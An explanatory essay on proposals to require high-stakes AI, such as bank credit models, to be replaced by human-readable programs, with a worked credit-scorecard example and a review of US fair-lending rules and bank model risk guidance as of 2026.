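# Should regulators require high-stakes AI to be distilled into inspectable programs?

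## What the proposal says and what it assumes

Some researchers want the law to bar artificial intelligence (AI) systems from making decisions that can change a person's life until their developers have turned what the systems have learned into programs that people can read and check. Suppose a bank uses a neural network, the type of model behind most of today's AI, to assess loan applications, and turns down a woman with a steady job because of the network's output. She complains, and the regulator asks the bank for the rule it applied. The bank can provide her application, her score of 0.31, the cut-off of 0.40 and even the entire network, but it can't provide a rule because nobody wrote one.

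### Why the bank has no rule to show

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. To train the network, the bank's engineers feed it old applications, measure how far its predictions fall from what the borrowers actually did, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network predicts defaults well, and whatever it has learned about borrowers is stored in the weights. The engineers chose the training procedure but not the behaviour it produced. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of such training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily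 decipher".

Networks are hard to inspect partly because they spread their work around. Each unit connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to do many jobs at once, so an inspector cannot expect to find one unit for short credit histories and another for missed payments. The weights are also partly arbitrary. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with networks that carry a list of internal numbers, h, from one step to the next. In the simplest case the update is h → Wh + Vx + b, where x is the new input, and the output depends on h only through Uh. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV, b with Ab and U with UA⁻¹ changes the internal numbers from h to Ah but leaves the outputs exactly the same. One example is doubling everything that flows into one unit and halving everything that flows out. Training starts from random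 weights, so it lands on one of these equivalent versions by chance, and two banks could have networks that treat every applicant identically but share almost no weights.

Such a model is usually called a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, applied the term in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that their owners keep secret. She put COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions, in the second group, because its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. Publication would fix that kind of opacity but would not make the bank's network understandable.

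*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the recommendation code that the social network X has published, partly answers the question of what would count as an inspectable program. It sorts the code's components into four tiers. In the first, the repository holds both the logic and the values it runs with, so an auditor can reconstruct the behaviour from the code alone. In the second, the logic is visible but the live values are kept elsewhere. For example, the code gives 0.75 as the factor for down-weighting posts from accounts a viewer does not follow, but X may override that number in production. The third tier consists of calls to outside services that the auditor cannot open, and the fourth consists of components that appear only as a name.

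A neural network with published weights would be in the top tier, though, because all of it is available, so an inspectable program must be legible as well as complete. In *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, an early proposal that learning systems should output source code, Juliano (2019) conceded that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model". His example was a function with a string of random characters for a name and nine unlabelled inputs. An inspectable program is therefore a decision procedure in explicit rules, arithmetic or code that a qualified person can read and trace from input to output, with nothing that matters hidden.

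### Four ways to comply

The bank could drop the network and train an interpretable model, one simple enough from the start that people can follow its actual computation. This could be a short list of if-then rules, or a scorecard, which adds up points for a few characteristics and compares the total with a cut-off. An algorithm still learns the rules from data, under a constraint on size. In one version that Rudin describes, the algorithm minimises the share of past cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it includes another rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

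If the bank would rather keep what its network has learned, it can use distillation, which transfers what one model (the teacher) has learned to another model or program (the student). The bank runs a large number of applications through the network, records the answers, and trains a small scorecard or rule list to reproduce them. The student learns only from those answers. AI developers often distil a large network into a smaller one, which is no easier to read, but this proposal requires the student to be inspectable. The measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and teacher agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy because the student may be right where the two disagree. Fidelity also depends on which applications the bank picks for the test.

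Decompilation derives the program from the network's internal computation. Michaud and colleagues automatically decompiled small networks, trained on simple tasks with lists of numbers, into Python code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled small transformers, the design that language models use. Their work also shows why "turn it into code" is a weak demand on its own. Under a simplifying assumption, they proved that an exact translation always exists for one well-known transformer design, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The hard part is pruning it to something short. They accept the pruned program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

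The bank could instead have an AI write the program. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a language model that looks at labelled examples, proposes a short program, checks its errors and tries again. Given 100 examples of 100-digit numbers, some of them prime, the model began with rules about digits and ended with Miller–Rabin, a standard test for primes. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the AI generates code once and, after validation, the code runs without the AI. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) covers a more demanding variant called vericoding, in which the AI has to supply code that a computer can prove correct against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. When an AI writes a lending rule from past loans, there may be no earlier network to imitate, so only the rule's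 accuracy can be measured and not its fidelity.

### Replacing the model or accompanying it

Once the bank has a program, it matters a great deal whether the program or the network decides the next application.

If the program has a fidelity of 90% and the bank handles 20,000 applications a year, the program and the network disagree on 2,000 of them. If the bank has replaced the network with the program, those 2,000 people get a different answer from the one the network would have given, perhaps a worse one, but the written rule is what decided their cases. If the network still decides, the program is a post-hoc explanation, and for those 2,000 people it explains a decision the bank did not make. Rudin objects to such explanations partly because one that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary, so any bank that still needs its network has an explanation that is wrong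 somewhere. Even where the outputs match, the reasons may differ. She points out that if a model uses age and criminal record, a program could reproduce its predictions by using race, which correlates with both, even though the model did not use race.

Some cases are mixed. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports short programs that imitate attention heads, the components of a language model that control which earlier words feed into the next step. Replacing the original heads with these programs did not change the model's behaviour much. This is a stronger test than comparing each program with the head it imitates, because the model now depends on the program being right. But the programs replace only parts of the model, and an inspector would still have to deal with a neural network everywhere else.

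The proposal in its strict form demands full replacement. The network may teach, and then it has to go.

### Who proposes what

The best-known version of the rule is in Rudin's statement *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*. She asked regulators to aim for "NO black box models for high stakes decisions that deeply affect someone's life", with an exception only where "no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". The statement was one of the participants' papers for the seventh AI Insight Forum, on transparency and copyright, held on 29 November 2023. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened the forum with the remarks in Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*. The session was closed to the public, but Schumer released the papers, according to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023).

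The rule is narrower than that wording suggests. Rudin confined it to tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with named columns, and to uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. She argues that simple models do as well as complex ones in these cases. She would also make exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or where humans can easily check the result. A clerk can see at a glance whether software has misread a postcode, for example, but would have to wait three years to check a prediction that a loan will go bad by then.

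Rudin counted at least bail and parole, home loans, and many health care decisions as "high-stakes". *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, contrasts such decisions with handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative may be too many.

Her 2018 paper had suggested a weaker rule, which would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model *exists*. The Senate version applies when one *can be constructed*, so it seems to cover a bank that never tried to build one. The earlier paper also suggested a fallback that would let firms keep their black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and it warned that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

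Rudin's rule would not strictly require distillation. A bank could comply by building a scorecard directly from its loan records, without distilling another model. If its network outperformed every interpretable model, the bank could keep the network, which a strict distillation mandate would forbid. Her rule also does not cover general-purpose models, the large systems that handle many kinds of task. In Gulan's interview *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin said that researchers do not even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT.

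*Provably Safe Systems* (2023) is by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. They worry about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. They want every deployed system of this kind to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A simple checker can verify the proof. Neural networks could help discover the algorithms and write the code, but the deployed system would generally not be a neural network, a view they call controversial. Hardware makers would have to build chips that run only code with a valid proof.

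Tegmark and Omohundro go much further than Rudin, with no exception for a network that performs better. They ask for less on one point, because they want humans to control the specification but rely on a machine to check the proof. A program of ten million lines that nobody could follow would therefore pass if its proof held, but Rudin would reject it. The strict mandate takes its ban on running the network from Tegmark and Omohundro and its requirement that humans can read the program from Rudin, though neither source asks for quite that combination.

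*Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts that by 2031 medical regulators will move towards guidance in favour of models that are interpretable by construction, at least for AI that makes high-stakes decisions on its own. Such guidance would still fall well short of a ban on other models.

### The four premises

A mandate makes sense only if developers can produce the program. The evidence that they can differs sharply between a bank's model for predicting loan defaults and a chatbot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats interpretable models as fully auditable but says developers must test each time whether they are as accurate as the alternatives. It classes the study of networks' internal workings, on which decompilation depends, as immature and "not yet a compliance instrument". *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute,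 lists distilling learned algorithms into code among the ways to make AI "safe by design", but places that work in a family of methods that cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

The proposal also assumes that reading the program will reveal the faults that matter. Reading clearly can reveal some faults, as in Rudin's example in the Gulan interview of a borrower who is refused a loan and discovers that the model used incorrect data from her account. But an inspector can easily understand a rule that deducts points for less than two years at an address and still not know whether short stays predict default, or whether the bank's records left out the people for whom they don't.

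The third premise is that the gain exceeds the loss. Critics first mention the loss of accuracy, which is a problem only for the strict mandate, since Rudin's rule never obliges anyone to accept a less accurate model. Other drawbacks apply to both. Rudin grants that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expert time to build, and that firms that charge for each prediction could lose their profits. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Schumer told the same forum that forcing companies to reveal unnecessary amounts of intellectual property would be harmful.

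A law must also define the requirement and be enforceable. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the field and that no all-purpose definition is possible, which makes a statute hard to draft. Her exception would be hard to enforce, because a bank that wants to keep its network has to show that no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed, which it can never quite prove. It can only report that it searched and found none, and a regulator would have to judge how thorough the search was.

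## Credit scorecards as inspectable programs already in use

Lenders have used credit scorecards, which are inspectable programs, for decades. A scorecard fits on a page, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the score as a sum that people can easily work out by hand. Scorecards therefore give some idea of what a bank, a refused applicant and a regulator would gain if the law required every high-stakes model to be readable.

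### From loan records to points

The bank starts with old loans whose outcome it knows, say 20,000 that borrowers repaid and 1,000 on which they defaulted. Its analysts choose a few characteristics and divide each into bands. For example, they might divide utilisation, the share of their credit-card limits that borrowers were using, into under 30%, 30% to 70% and over 70%. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which sets out the usual workflow, lists stability over time and ease of interpretation among the reasons for banding. Missing answers typically get their own band. Banding loses some detail, because a borrower at 71% looks the same as one at 99%.

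Next, the analysts give each band a number called its weight of evidence (WoE). *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as

WoE = ln(share of good borrowers in the band ÷ share of bad borrowers in the band)

where good borrowers are those who repaid and ln is the natural logarithm. If 60% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones used less than 30% of their limits, that band has a WoE of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the middle band holds 25% of each group, its WoE is ln 1, which is zero, so being in it is no evidence either way. That leaves 15% of the good borrowers and 45% of the bad ones in the top band, for a WoE of ln(1/3), or about −1.10.

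The analysts can't simply add up these numbers across characteristics, because characteristics overlap. People who use most of their limits often miss payments too, and a plain sum would count the same money trouble twice. So the analysts fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which finds the weights b that best predict repayment when all the characteristics are in the model together:

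ln(odds) = a + b₁WoE₁ + b₂WoE₂ + b₃WoE₃ + b₄WoE₄

The odds are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. Suppose the regression gives utilisation a weight of 0.8 and sets a to 2.996, the logarithm of the 20-to-1 odds across all the bank's records.

Log odds are awkward for staff to use, so the bank converts them to a friendlier scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds), with factor = (points that double the odds) ÷ ln 2

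Say the bank wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and every 20 extra points to double the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to their logarithm, so the factor is 20 ÷ 0.693, or about 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9.

Putting the regression into this formula gives the points. The constant part is 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.996, about 588.3, and the bank splits it equally among the four lines of the card, at about 147 each. The utilisation line then adds 28.85 × 0.8 × WoE, which is +16 for the lowest band, nothing for the middle one and −25 for the highest. After rounding, the three bands are worth 163, 147 and 122 points. The same arithmetic fills in the other lines of this invented card:

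| Characteristic | Points for each band |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 158. One: 128. Two or more: 104 |
| Share of card limits in use | Under 30%: 163. 30% to 70%: 147. Over 70%: 122 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years: 126. 2 to 7 years: 142. Over 7 years: 160 |
| Time at current address | Under 2 years: 138. 2 years or more: 151 |

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 580, which corresponds to odds of 15 to 1.

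### Scoring one applicant

Suppose the woman with the steady job, whom the bank's neural network turned down, applies to a bank that uses this card. She has missed no payments, uses 85% of her card limits, opened her oldest account three years ago and moved house 14 months ago. She gets 158 + 122 + 142 + 138 = 560 points, 20 short of the cut-off. Her odds of repaying are 7.5 to 1 (a default risk of about 12%), half what the bank requires.

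Anyone with the scorecard can also see what would have changed the decision. Paying her credit cards down to 60% of their limits would have raised her score to 585 and got her the loan, while another ten months at her address would have raised it only to 573.

The card is this easy to follow partly because it ignores how characteristics interact. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that utilisation of 85% gets the same WoE in a fifteen-year credit record with no missed payments as in a two-year record with recent missed payments. The regression weights don't fix this because they are the same for every applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit data in which the age of a credit record counts for or against an applicant depending on utilisation, and found that ordinary WoE often missed this interaction. An analyst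 could add a line to the card for the combination, but would first have to suspect that it matters.

### Why the bank must give reasons

A US lender that turns down an applicant can't just tell her that she scored 560. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Under section 1002.9(b) of the regulation, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender must either include the reasons or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them.

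The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has approved two ways of getting reasons from a scorecard. Both appear in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each line with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants, and report the lines where she falls furthest short. It may also use any other method with substantially similar results. With some invented averages, the comparison for this applicant looks like this:

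| Characteristic | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 158 | 143 | +15 | 148 | +10 |
| Card limits in use | 122 | 145 | −23 | 150 | −28 |
| Age of oldest account | 142 | 148 | −6 | 153 | −11 |
| Time at address | 138 | 147 | −9 | 147 | −9 |

Utilisation is the first reason under both methods. If the bank gives two reasons, the second is her time at the address under one method and the age of her oldest account under the other. So the bank still has a choice about what to tell her, even though it can read every number on its scorecard.

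The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may not omit a principal reason, and it must give the real ones even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the CFPB's example of a car's age. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Our applicant could therefore receive a lawful letter with two short phrases on it and none of the points, bands or cut-off that the bank's own staff can see.

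These rules also don't require lenders to use scorecards. A lender may use a black-box model if it can find the specific reasons for each refusal and report them accurately. The rules are therefore a precedent for requiring explanations of decisions more than for banning unreadable models.

### When the model is not a scorecard

In June 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that the duty to give specific reasons applies even when a lender bases credit decisions on complex algorithms. A lender could not use its model's complexity to excuse a vague notice. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, including this circular and a later one on the proper use of its sample refusal forms.

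The withdrawal removed an official statement of how the law applies to algorithms, but the act itself still stands. The commentary still requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", with no exemption for complicated models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists the section on refusal notices among the parts of the regulation that the bureau left unchanged when it rewrote others in 2026. For lenders, the withdrawal mainly makes the law less clear, though it also removes a sign to applicants that the federal regulator intended to enforce the requirement.

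The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how many lenders have moved to machine learning is indirect. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) presents a way to convert a machine-learning score to match the range and odds of an existing score, including the number of points that doubles the odds. Lenders would need this to fit a new model into procedures designed around an old one. A familiar three-digit score therefore doesn't prove that a readable scorecard produced it. Sudjianto and Burakov treat gradient-boosted trees as the lender's working model. These are large collections of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Both papers suggest that the industry takes such models seriously, but they don't show what share of loans the models decide.

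Getting reasons from boosted trees takes more than subtraction. Sudjianto and Burakov take the difference in estimated risk between the refused applicant and a real applicant who barely passed, then divide it among the characteristics. In a model with interactions, a characteristic's share depends on which others have already been switched from one applicant's values to the other's. Shapley attribution, the usual remedy, averages the share over every possible order of switching. Sudjianto and Burakov also treat card balance, card limit and utilisation as a single block, because utilisation is balance divided by limit and changing one without the others would create an impossible credit record.

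In their simulation, one refused applicant had a recent serious missed payment and utilisation of 53%. Her missed payments contributed most to the gap between her and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With the same record and the same model, her card debt contributed most when she was compared instead with people who had passed despite similar payment histories, and whose utilisation averaged 27%.

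The choice of comparison group mattered on the four-line card too, so machine learning did not create this problem, but boosted trees make the answer harder for somebody else to check. With the card, a regulator needs only two columns of averages. With boosted trees, the regulator also needs the model, the comparison records and the attribution method, and has to trust that the method measures the right thing. Sudjianto and Burakov show how easily a factor's evidence about default gets confused with its share of the gap in the score. If learning about an applicant's card debt raises her estimated default risk from 10% to 20%, her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, and the debt supplies ln 2.25, or about 0.81, units of evidence. But if the rest of her record already reveals the same trouble, card debt may add little evidence about default even though it accounts for much of the gap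 in her score. They stress that only the gap in the score is relevant to a refusal notice.

Lenders can make a model's decisions easier to explain by restricting the model. For example, they can prevent it from lowering an applicant's estimated risk because she missed another payment, which rules out reasons that make no sense to her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) proposes keeping a logistic scorecard and adding machine learning to capture what the scorecard misses. The scorecard part can still be broken down line by line, but whoever writes the notice also has to account for the machine-learning part.

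### What the card does not show

Some legal faults can be found just by reading a scorecard. Regulation B lets lenders score age if their system is statistically sound, but bars every other protected characteristic as a variable. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a card that gives points for age must give people aged 62 or over at least as many as the most favoured younger group. An inspector can check both rules in a minute by reading the list of variables and comparing the points for each age group. With a neural network, the inspector could check the list of inputs just as quickly, but not how the network uses age.

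A line that looks harmless, such as time at current address, is harder to judge because it may stand in for a characteristic that the lender is not allowed to use. Suppose that 30% of applicants in ethnic group A have moved within the past two years, compared with 60% in group B. Among applicants with 429 to 441 points from the other three lines, those who have moved within two years get 138 more points and are refused, while the rest get 151 and are accepted. If each group has 1,000 such applicants, and they move as often as the rest of their group, the bank refuses 300 people from group A and 600 from group B. Nobody could work that out from the card alone, because it has no line for ethnicity and doesn't show how often each group moves.

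The line may be justified despite the gap, if recent movers default more often in both groups. But if most of the bank's past borrowers came from group A, the points mainly reflect how people in group A behave, and movers in group B may repay as reliably as anyone. To find out, the bank needs repayment records for each group. These may be sparse because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, a lender usually learns how a loan turns out only if it granted the loan.

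A lender may not know its applicants' race. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from collecting that data, with exceptions such as certain home loans, where collection is compulsory. Where no exception applies, a lender that wants to compare refusal rates by race has to estimate each applicant's race from other information. Reading a scorecard won't reveal the fault that matters most under anti-discrimination law, and the missing data makes that fault harder to find by testing.

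### The end of the effects test

Until recently, Regulation B gave lenders a legal reason to look for such gaps. Since 1977 it had recognised an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability. A practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably meet it as well. Our bank might have had to show that time at an address predicts default, and that no other characteristic would predict it as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

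The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, removed the test, effective 21 July. The bureau reasoned that the act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but does not mention the effects of a lender's actions, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The bureau also deleted a warning in its commentary that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test, but kept an adjacent sentence that describes scoring systems as generally treating all applicants objectively.

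Stand-ins remain unlawful under the revised regulation if a lender designs or applies them intending to help or harm a protected group. NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and that some state laws may allow them for other credit. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

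The federal change may not last either. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court in Washington to overturn it. The other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders comply with fair-lending law. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and both sides have until January 2027 to finish their written arguments.

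It is unclear whether this change makes readable models more or less valuable. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* describes it as shifting lenders' risk from statistical outcomes to how they make and document decisions. On that view, a scorecard is more valuable than before. If a bank added the address line after somebody noticed that it would screen out group B, investigators with the card can see the line, ask who proposed it and demand the analysis behind it. In a black-box model, the same choice could go unnoticed among thousands of others. An honest lender also benefits from a scorecard, because it can give a business reason for every line.

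But a card rarely reveals intent. Evidence of intent is in emails and minutes, and in many cases there is none to find, because an algorithm picked the characteristic for its predictive power. Under the old test, if an analyst traced a gap to the address line, the bank might have had to change it. Now the bank can keep the line even after learning its effect, provided that harming group B is not the purpose. It may prefer not to look, since evidence that it knew would be awkward in court. Banks also have less incentive to choose a simple model. The CFPB argued that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and users and so impair the use of AI models to expand access to credit, while opponents of the rule argued that intentional discrimination is hardest to prove when models are AI-driven.

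The argument that readable scorecards have become less valuable seems stronger for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without their own effects test, because most stand-ins probably arise by accident and federal law no longer gives anyone a claim against accidental ones. For mortgages, and in states that kept the test, a readable card is as useful as it was. Once outcome data reveal a gap between groups, the bank can remove the address line, rescore its past applicants and see how many more people in group B would have passed. It can then estimate from its repayment records how many more loans would have gone bad.

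## What bank supervisors require of models

While the law on refusal notices protects applicants, bank supervisors worry that a bank will lose money by trusting a bad model. They have dealt with credit scoring models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on examining them. If that experience led regulators to demand readable models, the demand should appear in their guidance.

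Under the approach that US bank supervisors call model risk management, a bank should document the models it relies on, have independent experts check them, and monitor how they perform. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out this approach in joint guidance in April 2011, usually known by the Fed's number for it, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

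### Which models matter most

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The neural network that gave the refused applicant a score of 0.31 clearly fits this definition, as do the boosted trees that some lenders use. The guidance applies the same principles to all such models.

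How rigorously a bank should check a model depends mainly on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if its purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A model used to decide $5 billion of car loans therefore needs rigorous checks. If another model is used to decide 300 emergency loans a year in a pilot scheme, the bank may judge it immaterial, and then need only keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

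According to the agencies, complexity also raises a model's inherent risk, so a bank that chooses a scorecard over a neural network can expect to spend less effort checking it. This gives banks a mild incentive to use interpretable models, though a bank that expects a neural network to earn more can pay for the extra checks.

Materiality measures a model's importance to the bank, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. In the proposal for inspectable programs, "high-stakes" means important to the person affected. A model can therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other. The 300 people who ask for emergency loans may have more to lose than most car buyers, but their model could get the least scrutiny of any in the bank.

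### How a bank checks a model

The central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need the expertise to find the model's weaknesses, the independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Suppose the team that built the default network treated every blank employment field as unemployment. A good challenger would ask why, test the alternative, and be able to delay the launch until the team had an answer. The challenger can work for the same bank. The agencies say the quality of the review depends more on its rigour than on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

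Challenge begins while the team is building the model and continues for as long as the bank uses it. A more formal validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation if it pays closer attention to the model's limitations, perhaps by restricting its use.

Validation includes an assessment of conceptual soundness, in which reviewers judge whether the model's design makes sense. They examine the choice of data, the assumptions, and the developers' judgements and tests. Reviewers can ask why each line of a scorecard should predict repayment, but they can't do this with a neural network. The agencies allow for this, saying that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that for others it may be more practical to use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking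 to other models".

That is the guidance's only mention of interpretability. Interpretability measures would include the post-hoc methods that divide a score among an applicant's characteristics. Benchmarking means running a second model on the same applications and investigating where the results differ. A bank could therefore validate its network partly by comparing it with a scorecard, then keep using the network. Under a strict distillation mandate, the bank would have to replace the network with the scorecard.

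Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. On the four-line scorecard, the cut-off of 580 points meant odds of repayment of 15 to 1, so of 1,600 borrowers who scored about 580, the bank would expect 100 to default. If 160 default instead, the odds are 9 to 1, which is what a score of 565 used to mean. The bank could raise its cut-off or refit the card to newer loans.

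Reading the card would not have revealed the problem, because the borrowers had changed while the card stayed the same. Since the comparison needs only scores and repayment records, it works equally well on a neural network that nobody can read. This is probably the best argument for regulating the checks instead of the form of the model.

But the comparison takes time, and a bank that waits three years to see whether loans go bad may make many bad loans in the meantime. Before launch, developers can test a model out of sample, on loans they held back when building it, and out of time, on loans from a different period. After launch, the agencies expect ongoing monitoring for changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. For example, if the bank starts lending through a phone app and its applicants become much younger, it can review the model again before the first of them defaults.

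Many banks buy their models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold proprietary code, data or methodology. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. But they don't tell the bank to refuse a model whose code it can't see, so they tolerate secret models as well as incomprehensible ones.

### How binding the guidance is

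SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that it sets no prescriptive requirements and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The difference is small, because a footnote in the joint text preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can't object solely because a bank never validated its default model, but can object if that failure has put the bank in danger.

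The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to smaller banks mainly if they have unusually many or complex models, or activities outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had read it that way.

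Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. But Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

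### Generative AI falls outside

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. Other AI models remain in scope. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that predicts defaults from columns of data, but not a language model that reads a loan application and recommends a decision, even though either can lead to a refusal and the language model is harder to understand.

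A bank still has to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators held back because the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance, and that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

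In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have issued it by early December. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes their earlier request, in March 2021, when five federal agencies asked financial institutions how they managed the risks of AI and what made it hard to adopt.

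State supervisors moved first, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework on 16 September 2026 to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial firms, according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting uses by risk. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it covers generative AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the framework could reach many of the smaller banks that SR 26-2 mostly does not cover. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that a week later, state attorneys general were urging Congress to move in the opposite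 direction from the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance.

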